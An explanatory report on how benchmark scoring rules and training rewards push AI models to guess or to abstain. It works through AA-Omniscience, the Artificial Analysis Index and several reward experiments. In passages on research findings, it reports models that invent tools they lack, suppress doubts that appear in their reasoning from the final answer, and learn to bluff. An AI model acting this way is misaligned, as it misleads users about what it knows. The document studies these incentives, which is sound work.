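An extra answer with probability p of being right adds, on average, 2p to the top of the fraction for every 1 it adds to the bottom, so it raises the score when p is greater than F/2, half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.4 should therefore answer whenever it is more than 20% sure, and the threshold is never above 50% for any model. The F-score thus discourages wild guesses but still rewards quite doubtful ones, especially from weak models. On the original SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini gets an F-score of 23.4% and o4-mini gets 20.9%, which reverses their order under accuracy.

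SimpleQA's makers also suggested a plain error penalty, and AA-Omniscience adopts it with a penalty of one point. Jackson and colleagues, who work at Artificial Analysis, built the benchmark from 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The headline metric, which the researchers called the Omniscience Index, is the net score multiplied by 100:

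Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers)/(all questions)

The score runs from −100, if a model answers every question wrong, to 100, if it answers every question right. A score of 0 can mean that the model got as many right as wrong or that it never answered. As with any score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

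The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not get right. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5 on its high setting got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored higher, at about −6, even though it got only 16% right. Its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on only about 22% of all questions.

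Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation but found that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Before each question, the researchers tell models that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrong, but not how much better. The rubric is therefore only partly open, because the researchers disclose that errors are penalized but not that the confidence threshold is 50%.

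The benchmark has a category for answers that are accurate but lack the right level of detail. If the correct figure is 24.8, for example, an answer of "25" is partly correct and gets neither a point nor a penalty. Hedged answers can also score zero. In one marking example, a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, one of whom is correct. The grader counts this as not attempted, so it scores the same as a bare "I don't know", although a reader might find it more useful.

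### How the Intelligence Index treats abstention

AA-Omniscience is also part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one headline metric. The table shows how each one counted in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, and what a model gets if it declines a question or task.

| Evaluation | Weight | What earns credit | Result of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
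| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Good business documents, judged against a checklist and other models' work | Not specified |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completing office tasks without breaking set limits | Zero |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Meeting every criterion for an answer about a long document | Zero |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Software changes fit for a project to accept | In effect zero |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Passing every test on a computing task | In effect zero |
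| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Passing every test on a scientific computing task | In effect zero |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Correct answers to research-level physics problems | Zero |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding hallucinations (5%) | Credit in the 5% part |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Correct answers to expert-level questions | Zero |

Only the 5% for avoiding hallucinations clearly rewards abstention. That 5% depends on the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. The index doesn't use the net score, which is AA-Omniscience's headline metric.

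Models are still asked for their confidence on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but only correct answers count towards the index. Of these questions, 272 include images. Models that cannot process images receive only the text, but Artificial Analysis still marks them on all 1,000 questions. Such a model would be right to say that it can't see the picture, but it would score better on average by guessing what the picture shows.

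Of the other benchmarks in the index, AutomationBench-AA comes closest to rewarding restraint. Models carry out tasks in simulated office software and get credit for each objective they complete, but a model that breaks one of the limits on what it may do gets zero for the whole task. Suppose a model has completed three of five objectives, worth 0.6 points, and attempting the fourth might break a limit. Success would raise the score to 0.8 and a breach would reduce it to zero, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.6/0.8, or 75%. A model that hasn't completed any objectives can't lose points by trying, much like a candidate with no points on a "select all that apply" question in the US nursing exam.

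### Giving up on a task

In many newer benchmarks, models complete a piece of work, which makes it harder to say what counts as "I don't know". In AA-Briefcase, a model works through the files of a simulated business project and produces documents such as reports. It can't get clarification from anyone, so if the instructions are unclear it has to make an assumption and record it.

In AA-Briefcase, the model can use a tool to abandon the task and give a reason. Artificial Analysis tells it to do so only if the work is impossible, for instance because essential files are missing, and not because the work is difficult. The methodology does not explain how abandoning a task affects the score. An abandoned task seems unlikely to earn much, since the judges would have no documents to assess.

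In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs outside the index, models read case documents and write memos, summaries and other legal work. Three AI judges mark the results against a checklist with a median of 55 criteria. An abandoned task scores zero. Under the headline metric, a task earns credit only when a judge passes every criterion, and a task with even one material hallucination also scores zero.

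The gate covers statements that contradict the case documents, cite material that isn't in them, or have no basis in them. It does not check whether the model states the law correctly. Artificial Analysis added the gate after studies by Harvey, the legal AI company behind the benchmark, found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one otherwise thorough response to another.

The gate discourages some guesses but not others. Suppose a model is unsure of the date on which a contract ended. If no criterion requires the date, including it can only hurt the model's score. If a criterion does require it, the model gets no credit for the task whether it omits the date or gets it wrong, so it should still guess because the guess might be right.

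Harvey LAB-AA also reports secondary scores that allow one or two missed criteria. Under these scores, a model that meets all the other criteria can leave out the date and keep its credit, whereas it would lose credit for this honest omission under the headline metric. A material hallucination would still reduce the secondary scores to zero.

Some evaluations outside the index reduce the value of guessing in other ways. AA-AnalystAgent gives credit for a data question only if a model answers it correctly five times out of five. A model with an independent 40% chance of guessing right each time would earn credit only about 1% of the time, although guessing would still score higher on average than abstaining. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, can subtract points for undesirable content. In MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records, a correct answer must name any gaps in the records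 that affect the conclusion.

### The confidence threshold in the index

Because the index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations, it has a confidence threshold of its own. Let a be a model's accuracy and w the share of all questions it answers wrongly. If no answers are partly correct, its hallucination rate h is w/(1 − a), and AA-Omniscience contributes

10a + 5(1 − h)

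points to the index, out of a possible 15.

Now suppose the model answers one more question instead of abstaining, with probability p of being right. A wrong answer raises the hallucination rate. A correct answer raises accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate slightly, because the same number of wrong answers is now a larger share of the questions the model did not get right. On a test with a large number of questions, N, the expected change in the index is

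(1/N) × [10p − 5(1 − p + hp)/(1 − a)].

This is positive when p is greater than

p* = 1/[2(1 − a) + (1 − h)].

For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%, which is equivalent to losing two points for each wrong answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would therefore help the model's net score but hurt its position in the index.

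The threshold depends on how the model is already doing:

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate 10% | Hallucination rate 50% | Hallucination rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 53% | 67% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 70% | 67% | 91% | Answering never pays |

The last cell shows an odd effect of using the hallucination rate. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right and 27 wrong, and abstains on three, contributes 7.50 points to the index. If it replaces one abstention with a correct answer, its accuracy rises to 71%, but its hallucination rate rises from 90% to 93% and its contribution falls to 7.44. The model therefore scores higher by abstaining, even when its answer is certain to be correct. A fixed penalty for each error does not have this problem.

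Abstaining also earns more here than under the net score. A model that abstained from every question would get 5 of the 15 points, because its accuracy would be zero but its non-hallucination rate would be perfect. A model that always guessed would need more than 50% accuracy to score higher.

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two weights, so it was the same in the June 2026 version, where the weights were 8% and 4%. It assumes that there are many questions, that the model can judge its chance of being right, and that no answers are partly correct. A partly correct answer affects both components in the same way as an abstention, so answering is less risky when the answer might be partly correct. If an answer has a 10% chance of being partly correct, the threshold falls by a tenth, from 67% to 60% in the main example.

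The calculation also leaves out the other 85% of the index. Suppose the model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate stops answering a tenth of the AA-Omniscience questions, on which its guesses had a 15% chance of being right. Its hallucination rate falls to 32%, and it gains about 0.75 points on the index. If it were equally cautious on the other evaluations, and those all worked like simple success rates, it would lose 1.5% of the remaining 85 points, or about 1.3 points. Its overall score would therefore fall, unless it abstained on AA-Omniscience and guessed on everything else.

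## How benchmark scores shape a model's behaviour in training and selection

Benchmark scores can affect how a model handles uncertainty through training or selection. A developer may train a model on benchmark-like questions and reward correct answers, or use scores to choose between versions of a model. A developer may also decide directly how its product should respond when unsure, which need not involve a benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes these three routes, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. Researchers have tested training rewards in controlled experiments, though mostly on small models that anyone can download. The claim that scores influence the choice between versions rests mainly on argument, because companies seldom explain such choices. Published policies provide some evidence of product decisions.

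### How a right-or-wrong reward removes "I don't know"

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then adjust it in several stages, known together as post-training. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For maths and factual questions, the program often uses accuracy scoring, which gives a score (or reward) of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

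Many of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and rescales the result. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two say "I don't know". The right-or-wrong reward averages 0.25. A three-way reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, averages −0.25.

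| Response | Number in group | Right-or-wrong reward minus average | Three-way reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, each wrong answer and each abstention loses the same amount. But the six attempts together gain 0.5 because two of them were correct, while the abstentions together lose 0.5, so training moves the model towards answering. If none of the eight responses is correct, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from the question. An abstention can never score above the average, and any lucky guess among the other responses puts it below.

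Under the three-way reward, by contrast, the group's average is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by eight. An abstention, which scores zero, therefore beats the average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Training then encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right. The threshold is 50%, the same as for the net score.

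*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced the model's abstentions almost to zero, while a three-way reward preserved them.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same loss with a different algorithm. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a right-or-wrong reward, and tested them before and after on questions that have no answer. In one such problem, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original, the numbers begin with 1. Without that fact the problem has no unique solution, but a model trained in the usual way assumed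 there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Training cut the rate at which models declined such questions by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B declined at most 1% of the questions in each of three test sets.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The reward was still right-or-wrong, but "I don't know" counted as the right answer to these problems. After this training, Llama declined 70% to 79% of the unanswerable questions, and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 85% to 99%. The smallest model's maths accuracy hardly changed. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school maths and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72% on another maths test.

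The remedy taught models to recognise faulty questions. This is useful, but easier to train than recognising when they don't know a fact, because a faulty question is the same for every model, while gaps in knowledge differ between models.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. In one question, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model could pass by saying "I don't know", pointing out that the weight is missing or asking for it. An AI judge decided which responses counted, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had also labelled.

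The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, where their training had made them stronger. Their written working often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem can't be solved, but fail to say so.

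Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, without any reinforcement learning of their own.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a more direct test on Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved in most situations after the models were trained to imitate example responses, and again after training on preferences between pairs of responses. It then fell after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards on maths and on following instructions. The main exception to this pattern was questions that lacked necessary context, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the imitation stage. The researchers suspect that such clear-cut rewards affect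 how a model treats questions without a clear answer.

### Inventing tools after learning maths

Many models can call tools, such as a clock, a calculator or a search engine. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that need one of 296 tools, but withheld the tool. For example, a model without access to a clock might be asked for the current time in a village. The honest response is to say that it can't tell the time, but some models make up a clock tool and report a time from it.

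The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems that involved no tools. As its maths improved, it invented or misused tools more often. Ravikumar attributes this to the reward, arguing that a model that earns points only for producing a number learns to always produce something.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues points to a different cause. They trained two versions of the same model to use tools, with identical data and rewards, but required only one to write out its reasoning before acting.

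| Version of the model | Invented tools when it had none | Invented or misused tools when it had an irrelevant one | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

If the reward alone had caused the increase, the two trained versions should have ended up much closer together. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is linked most closely to the reasoning step. However, the version that reasoned also learned the task far better, so training had presumably changed it more, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that larger change.

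Switching on a trained model's reasoning mode, with no further training, is a cleaner test of the effect of reasoning alone. In Qwen3-8B, this raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had none. So reasoning can raise the rate without any change in reward, though usually by less than in the training experiment. Reasoning and reward may also act together, if longer reasoning gives a model more chances to fill a gap with an assumption and the reward favours reaching an answer.

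### Training that pays for abstention

If one reward can train a model not to abstain, a different reward should be able to reverse that. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, using either a right-or-wrong reward or a three-way one. The models then answered questions from memory, and the table gives their average results on CRAG and three other question sets.

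| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped abstaining, and its correct answers rose by 4.6 points while its wrong answers rose by 10.2. Compared with the untrained version, the three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its accuracy by only about one point. Compared with right-or-wrong training, though, accuracy was nearly 6 points lower for Llama and 10 points lower for Qwen. That gap would matter to a developer who wants to rank highly on accuracy.

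When the models could consult documents, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4% with the three-way reward and to 52.2% with the right-or-wrong reward. Its share of wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% with the three-way reward and to 47.7% with the right-or-wrong one. Qwen's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 47.9% with the right-or-wrong reward but fell to 37.6% with the three-way one.

Developers can adjust how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for abstaining, which we can call r. If a correct answer earns 1 and an error −1, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability of being right. Answering therefore pays when p is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on CRAG, with documents:

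| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the best net score. But the net score has the same 50% threshold as that reward, so it was likely to favour the model trained with it. If an abstention is also worth half a point in the final marking, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward, like the best exam penalty, depends on how much harm errors do in practice.

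*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward in two smaller models, using medical entrance exam questions that each had four possible answers and an added "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
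| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and neither model ever abstained. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3%, but its correct answers fell almost as much, from 67.5% to 48.0%.

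Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training, it got slightly more questions wrong than right, so an answer lost a little on average while an abstention earned 0.3. Such a model does best by always abstaining unless it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A reward for abstention can therefore make a weak, poorly calibrated model useless. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

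The approach failed in another way on open-ended maths problems. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them, so the algorithm hardly ever had an abstention to reward. Training raised its accuracy to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it the phrase before reinforcement learning, using a set of examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right. A model that has stopped abstaining may not start again just because later training rewards it.

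### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to attach an honest probability to each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of −0.2. If it states 40%, it scores 0.64 when right and −0.16 when wrong, an average of 0.16. In general, a model that reports its true chance p of being right scores p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance. If the Brier penalty were used alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

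The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other benchmarks. Calibration error runs from 0 (perfect) to 1.

| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
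| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other benchmarks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other benchmarks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty made the model far better calibrated while barely reducing its accuracy. The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other benchmarks. Telling the model trained on that reward to think about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

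This improvement still gives the model no incentive to withhold a doubtful answer. A wild guess with an honest confidence label never loses points on average, because its expected score, p², is never below zero. A level 1 answer in University College London's certainty-based marking works in much the same way. A developer would still have to decide what users see when the stated confidence is 15%.

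### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers also use scores to decide which training data, methods and finished versions to keep. Kalai and colleagues argue that this favours guessing even if developers never train on benchmark questions, because changes that make a model more honest often lower its accuracy.

To demonstrate the problem, they tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. The table shows results with and without this check when the model was not told how errors would be scored.

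| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Net score, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, while one who looked at the net score would adopt it.

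The choice of score matters to buyers too. Ravikumar re-marked the published SimpleQA results of eight older models. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth on net score, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions and answered 5% of the full set correctly.

These calculations show which version a scoring rule would favour, but they aren't evidence that any company has chosen a model this way, and Kalai and colleagues name no such case. Companies consider many results before a release, along with cost, speed and safety. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA, so its lower score there evidently did not rule it out.

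Selection is less able than training to produce a new habit, because developers can choose only among the versions they have. But it can determine whether they keep using a training method. Developers choosing by accuracy would have picked the right-or-wrong reward over the three-way reward in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

### Deciding how the product should answer

A company can also specify the behaviour it wants. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy scoring conflicts with this ranking because it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score. But Kalai and colleagues point out that the ranking is vague. It fits any error penalty above zero, so it could justify answering at 5% confidence or refusing to answer below 95%.

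Instructions can change how often a model abstains without further training. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions by default, but on only 1.5% when Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that users don't normally see) describing situations where a model should not give a direct answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions.

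Instructions do not always work, however. When Yin and colleagues told their tool-using model not to use any tool it had not been given, the rate of invented tools fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses brought the rate down to 55.8%, but its score on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. A company that wants a more cautious product may therefore find that earlier training limits how much an instruction can change the model's behaviour.

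### Errors that begin in pretraining

Pretraining, as well as rewards and scores, may cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model will make errors after pretraining even if every statement in its training text is true.

Any language model can be used to judge whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The researchers prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in this kind of judging, apart from some correction terms. A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't judge a birthday it has never seen.

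An idea from Alan Turing gives an estimate of how many facts a model has never seen. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. With so many one-off mentions, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next birthday will be new is 200/1,000, or 20%. The model can only guess at a new birthday, and will almost always be wrong, so after pretraining it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, the capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

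The result assumes that the facts are random, that questions resemble the training text, and that the model is weakly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things occur in that text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text badly. Post-training can change a model so that its probabilities no longer match the training text, so the result does not mean that finished models have to guess.

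Pretraining also cannot explain the results of the experiments with rewards. Song et al. and Wei et al. each compared the same pretrained models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the abstentions disappeared after it. Pretraining helps explain why later stages have so many errors to correct, and rewarding guesses can explain why some of those errors remain.

### Raters who prefer confident answers

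Human preferences are another possible cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. If raters like a confident tone and don't check the facts, this process would reward bluffing even without a benchmark. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, including one on human feedback.

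The experiments that measured abstention do not clearly show that preference training makes it worse. Tülu 3 mostly abstained better after its preference-training stage. In Wei and colleagues' tests of models answering from memory, Llama abstained on 21.5% of questions after reinforcement learning from human feedback, up from 14.8%, while Qwen stayed at about 16%. But preference labels can come from AI judges as well as people, and neither study asked raters to choose between a confident error and an honest "I don't know", so the explanation remains plausible and these results do not rule it out.

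If it is right, new leaderboards would solve only part of the problem. Raters who prefer a fluent error to an abstention are also applying a scoring rule, and it is worse than accuracy, which gives both the same score. Developers would also have to change what they ask raters to reward, or have someone check the facts first.

### Whether post-training makes new benchmarks unnecessary

Developers can do this on their own. Ravikumar takes seriously the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already used post-training to make their models better at abstaining, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. The experiments with three-way rewards and Brier penalties support this objection, since they changed how models handle uncertainty without changing any public benchmark.

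Ravikumar replies that post-training narrows the gap mainly on questions where a model can detect its own uncertainty. Ravikumar conjectures that it does not help where the model is wrongly confident, and that new benchmarks are needed to close that part of the gap. If post-training alone brought the remaining error below 10% on a suitable test of unanswerable questions, Ravikumar would consider benchmark reform useful but not necessary.

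That test fits the conjecture poorly, as Ravikumar partly concedes. No model can tell the time without a clock, whereas the conjecture concerns false beliefs that differ between models. The supporting evidence is also indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues and Yin and colleagues show that some kinds of training reduce abstention in open models, but they do not show that efforts to make commercial models more honest have reached a limit.

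It is also unclear how much a new scoring rule would reduce confident errors. A model that is 95% sure of a false answer should still give it if the confidence threshold for answering is below 95%. A penalty for wrong answers would help only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to improve the model's calibration.

The accuracy that models lose by admitting uncertainty is a better argument for reform. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the three-way reward gave, on average, 6 to 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than those trained to be right as often as possible. As long as leaderboards rank models by accuracy, a company that accepts this loss will fall behind any equally capable rival whose model keeps guessing.

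## What models did after a major index began to count wrong answers

The experiments with rewards show that developers can make a model abstain more often. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index offers a rough way to study whether public rankings lead them to do so. AA-Omniscience came out on 16 November 2025, and version 4 of the index adopted it in January 2026, with a weight of 6.25% each for accuracy and for avoiding hallucinations. Because a prominent ranking had begun to penalize wrong answers, models from before and after the change form a natural experiment, a comparison made possible by an outside event rather than by a researcher.

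The rule change is a weak experiment because every developer faced it at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The results also come from the same test that created the incentive, and both that test and its weight in the index changed during the year.

The benchmark's makers hoped to influence developers. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues argued that marking without penalties gives "models (and the labs training them)" a reason to attempt every question. The new rule also affected rankings. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google's model led Claude Opus 4.6 by four points, and that its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. At the January weights, that drop added about 2.4 points to its score, more than half of the lead.

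### Results from three developers

The table tracks leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Version 1 of the test had 6,000 questions and version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000, so only results from the same version are directly comparable.

All the figures come from Artificial Analysis or are calculated from its published figures. The main sources for autumn 2026 are its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, *Gemini 4 Argon* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (all 2026). A tilde marks an accuracy or hallucination rate calculated from other figures, such as the net score. The last column is also calculated.

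| Model | Results as of | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | Nov 2025 | 1 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Feb 2026 | 1 | 55% | ~49% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Sept 2026 | 1 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
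| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 1 | 57% | ~86% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Sept 2026 | 1 | ~59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sept 2026 | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Sept 2026 | 1 | ~62% | 54% | 20% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | June 2026 | 1 | 65% | ~63% | 22% |
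| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 1 | 61% | ~62% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept 2026 | 1 | 67% | ~73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | ~69% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | ~65% | 50% | 17% |

The hallucination rate of Google's models fell sharply twice. Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as the benchmark, too early for the benchmark to have influenced it much, and it attempted nearly every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro knew about as much but gave roughly half as many wrong answers. xAI's models also changed early. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% at the benchmark's launch, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in spring 2026, at 17%.

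OpenAI's rate was still 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, long after the index had begun to count errors. It dropped to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. On version 1.1, with both models at maximum effort, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Chance alone would move a rate by only a point or two on a test of this size, so the rise is probably real.

During most of the year, Anthropic's models guessed on a growing share of the questions they did not get right. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude models had the three lowest rates. By October 2026, Gemini models had the two lowest, and Claude Fable 5.1's rate was above two-thirds. Claude Opus 5.5's was lower, at 50%.

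Anthropic's hallucination rate rose even though its newer model gave fewer wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 43 right and 33 wrong, and the other 24 were mostly abstentions. If a new version learned the answers to 20 of those 24 and changed in no other way, it would still get 33 wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 58% to 89%. This is because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not get right, and that total would fall from 57 to 37. Claude Fable 5.1 got only 24 wrong. Its users would see fewer false answers than before, but also far fewer admissions of ignorance.

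If the index were the main influence on how often models guess, the developers' results should have moved in the same direction at roughly the same time. Google's and xAI's did. OpenAI's rate fell only in September, when the incentive was probably weaker than at the start, since by June accuracy carried twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations. The results for Anthropic's flagship models moved the other way for months. The index may have encouraged some developers to reduce guessing, but it did not compel all of them to.

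### What fewer errors cost

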